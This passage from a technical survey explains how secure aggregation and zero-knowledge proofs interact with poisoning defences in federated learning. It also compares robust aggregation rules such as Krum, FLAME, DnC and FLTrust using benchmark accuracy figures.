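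### When the server sees only the sum

All the detectors above need to examine each client's update, but those updates can reveal private data. Xing and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct training samples from an update or work out whether a given sample was in the training set. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot do this.

A common method uses masks that cancel out. Suppose that three clients have updates of 1.0, 0.9 and −50. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 7 for the first and second clients, −4 for the first and third, and 12 for the second and third, the clients send

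- 1.0 + 7 − 4 = 4.0
- 0.9 − 7 + 12 = 5.9
- −50 + 4 − 12 = −58.0

The sum is −48.1, the same as the sum of the original updates. In a real system, large masks and suitable arithmetic make each message look random on its own. If a client drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore split their secrets into shares and distribute them beforehand, so that if enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks.

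The server in this example can see that the sum is strange, but not which clients are responsible. It can't sort the values to find a median, measure distances between updates as Krum does, or test each model on a dataset. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but doesn't stop clients from submitting malformed updates. Even norm bounding becomes harder, as *ByzSFL* (2025) observes, because the server can't measure or shorten an update it can't see.

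The server can require each client to prove that its hidden update is acceptable. The client first publishes a commitment, which fixes the update without revealing it, and then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed update has the required property. RoFL uses these proofs to limit the update's length and the size of its largest entry, and *Armadillo* (2025) does the same with a single server.

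The cryptographic arithmetic in these proofs wraps around like a clock, so a very long update could pass as a short one. For example, if the numbers wrap at 101, an update of (10, 1) has a squared length of 10² + 1² = 101, which counts as 0. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) avoids this by choosing sizes that keep every number in the proof below half the wrapping point. Its clients scale their updates to a fixed length, round them to whole numbers, and prove that the length is close to the required value and no entry is too large. Each proof is also tied to its training round, so a client can't reuse an old one.

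If each client must prove that its update has a fixed length, an attacker can't send an enormous update but can still choose any direction. In the ten-client example, all ten updates have length 1 and pass the check, so the result is 0.4, which is correct if the three unusual clients are honest and off by 0.6 if they are malicious. The server no longer tries to tell these cases apart and only limits the harm from accepting every update.

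Xing and colleagues try to check more than the size of a client's update. Their system compares each layer of the client's model with the previous global model, using several measures, and the client proves that its model passes. They argue that simpler checks fail when honest data vary and the attacker shrinks its update to fit the permitted range. They also use a form of secret sharing that identifies clients that send inconsistent shares. RoFL can detect this kind of disruption but not which client caused it, so the round has to start again.

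Proofs work best when a client can check its update against something public. The previous global model is suitable because every client has it, but an attacker can also use it to test an update before sending it. An FLTrust score could work the same way if the server published its reference update, but the attacker would then know which direction to imitate. A median or a Krum score depends on other clients' updates, which are secret. Some systems compute on encrypted updates instead, but Xing and colleagues point out that these designs usually need two or more servers that don't share information with one another.

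Proofs also add to the client's work. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking* reports that practical systems therefore keep the statements simple, which helps explain why several prove little more than a limit on size.

### Which defences hold up across settings

Most defences come with tests chosen by their designers. *SoK* compares 17 defences against 15 attacks, in 2,040 combinations. It uses MNIST and CIFAR10, with clients that take one training step or several passes over their data per round, and data that are similar across clients or moderately varied. Every client takes part in every round. Eight of the attacks are model-poisoning attacks, including those of Fang and colleagues, Baruch and colleagues, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

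The table gives average accuracy under model poisoning for some of the defences, with the two ways of training combined. DnC is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence.

| Defence | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, varied data | CIFAR10, similar data | CIFAR10, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| Krum | 71% | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Multi-Krum | 68% | 47% | 70% | 59% |
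| Trimmed mean | 74% | 44% | 63% | 60% |
| Median | 89% | 56% | 72% | 66% |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% | 75% | 60% |
| DnC | 96% | 70% | 76% | 64% |
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% | 74% | 70% |

Several defences work well when clients have similar data. When the data differ between clients, only FLTrust keeps its accuracy on MNIST, and Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean do worse than plain averaging. The theory predicts this pattern, because the minimum error for a server that has only the updates grows with heterogeneity. That limit doesn't apply to FLTrust, which also uses data held by the server. In the benchmark, the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is unusually favourable. FLTrust's lead would probably shrink if the server had to find its data elsewhere.

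Bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed specifically for varied data, did worst, averaging 39 per cent on MNIST and 41 per cent on CIFAR10. It shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies a robust rule to the averages, which differ less from one another than single updates do. But one malicious update can corrupt its group's average. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, and groups of two, up to four of the ten averages can be corrupted, just beyond what Krum's original proof allows.

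In a further test on MNIST, the benchmark raised the malicious share from 10 to 48 per cent of 50 clients. Average accuracy fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but only about 1 with FLTrust and DnC. DnC's aggregation took 735 times as long as plain averaging, while most of the simple robust rules took 15 to 53 times as long. One passage in the benchmark recommends FLAME against model poisoning, but a later one recommends FLTrust and DnC instead, and FLAME for data poisoning. The table's figures support the later passage.

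These averages are a poor guide to security, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best against a given defence. A rule with 95 per cent accuracy under seven attacks and 10 per cent under the eighth would average 84 per cent, near the top of the MNIST table. The benchmark also leaves out attacks that adjust to the server's response, such as PoisonedFL, so FLTrust's first place shows only that it resists the eight attacks tested.
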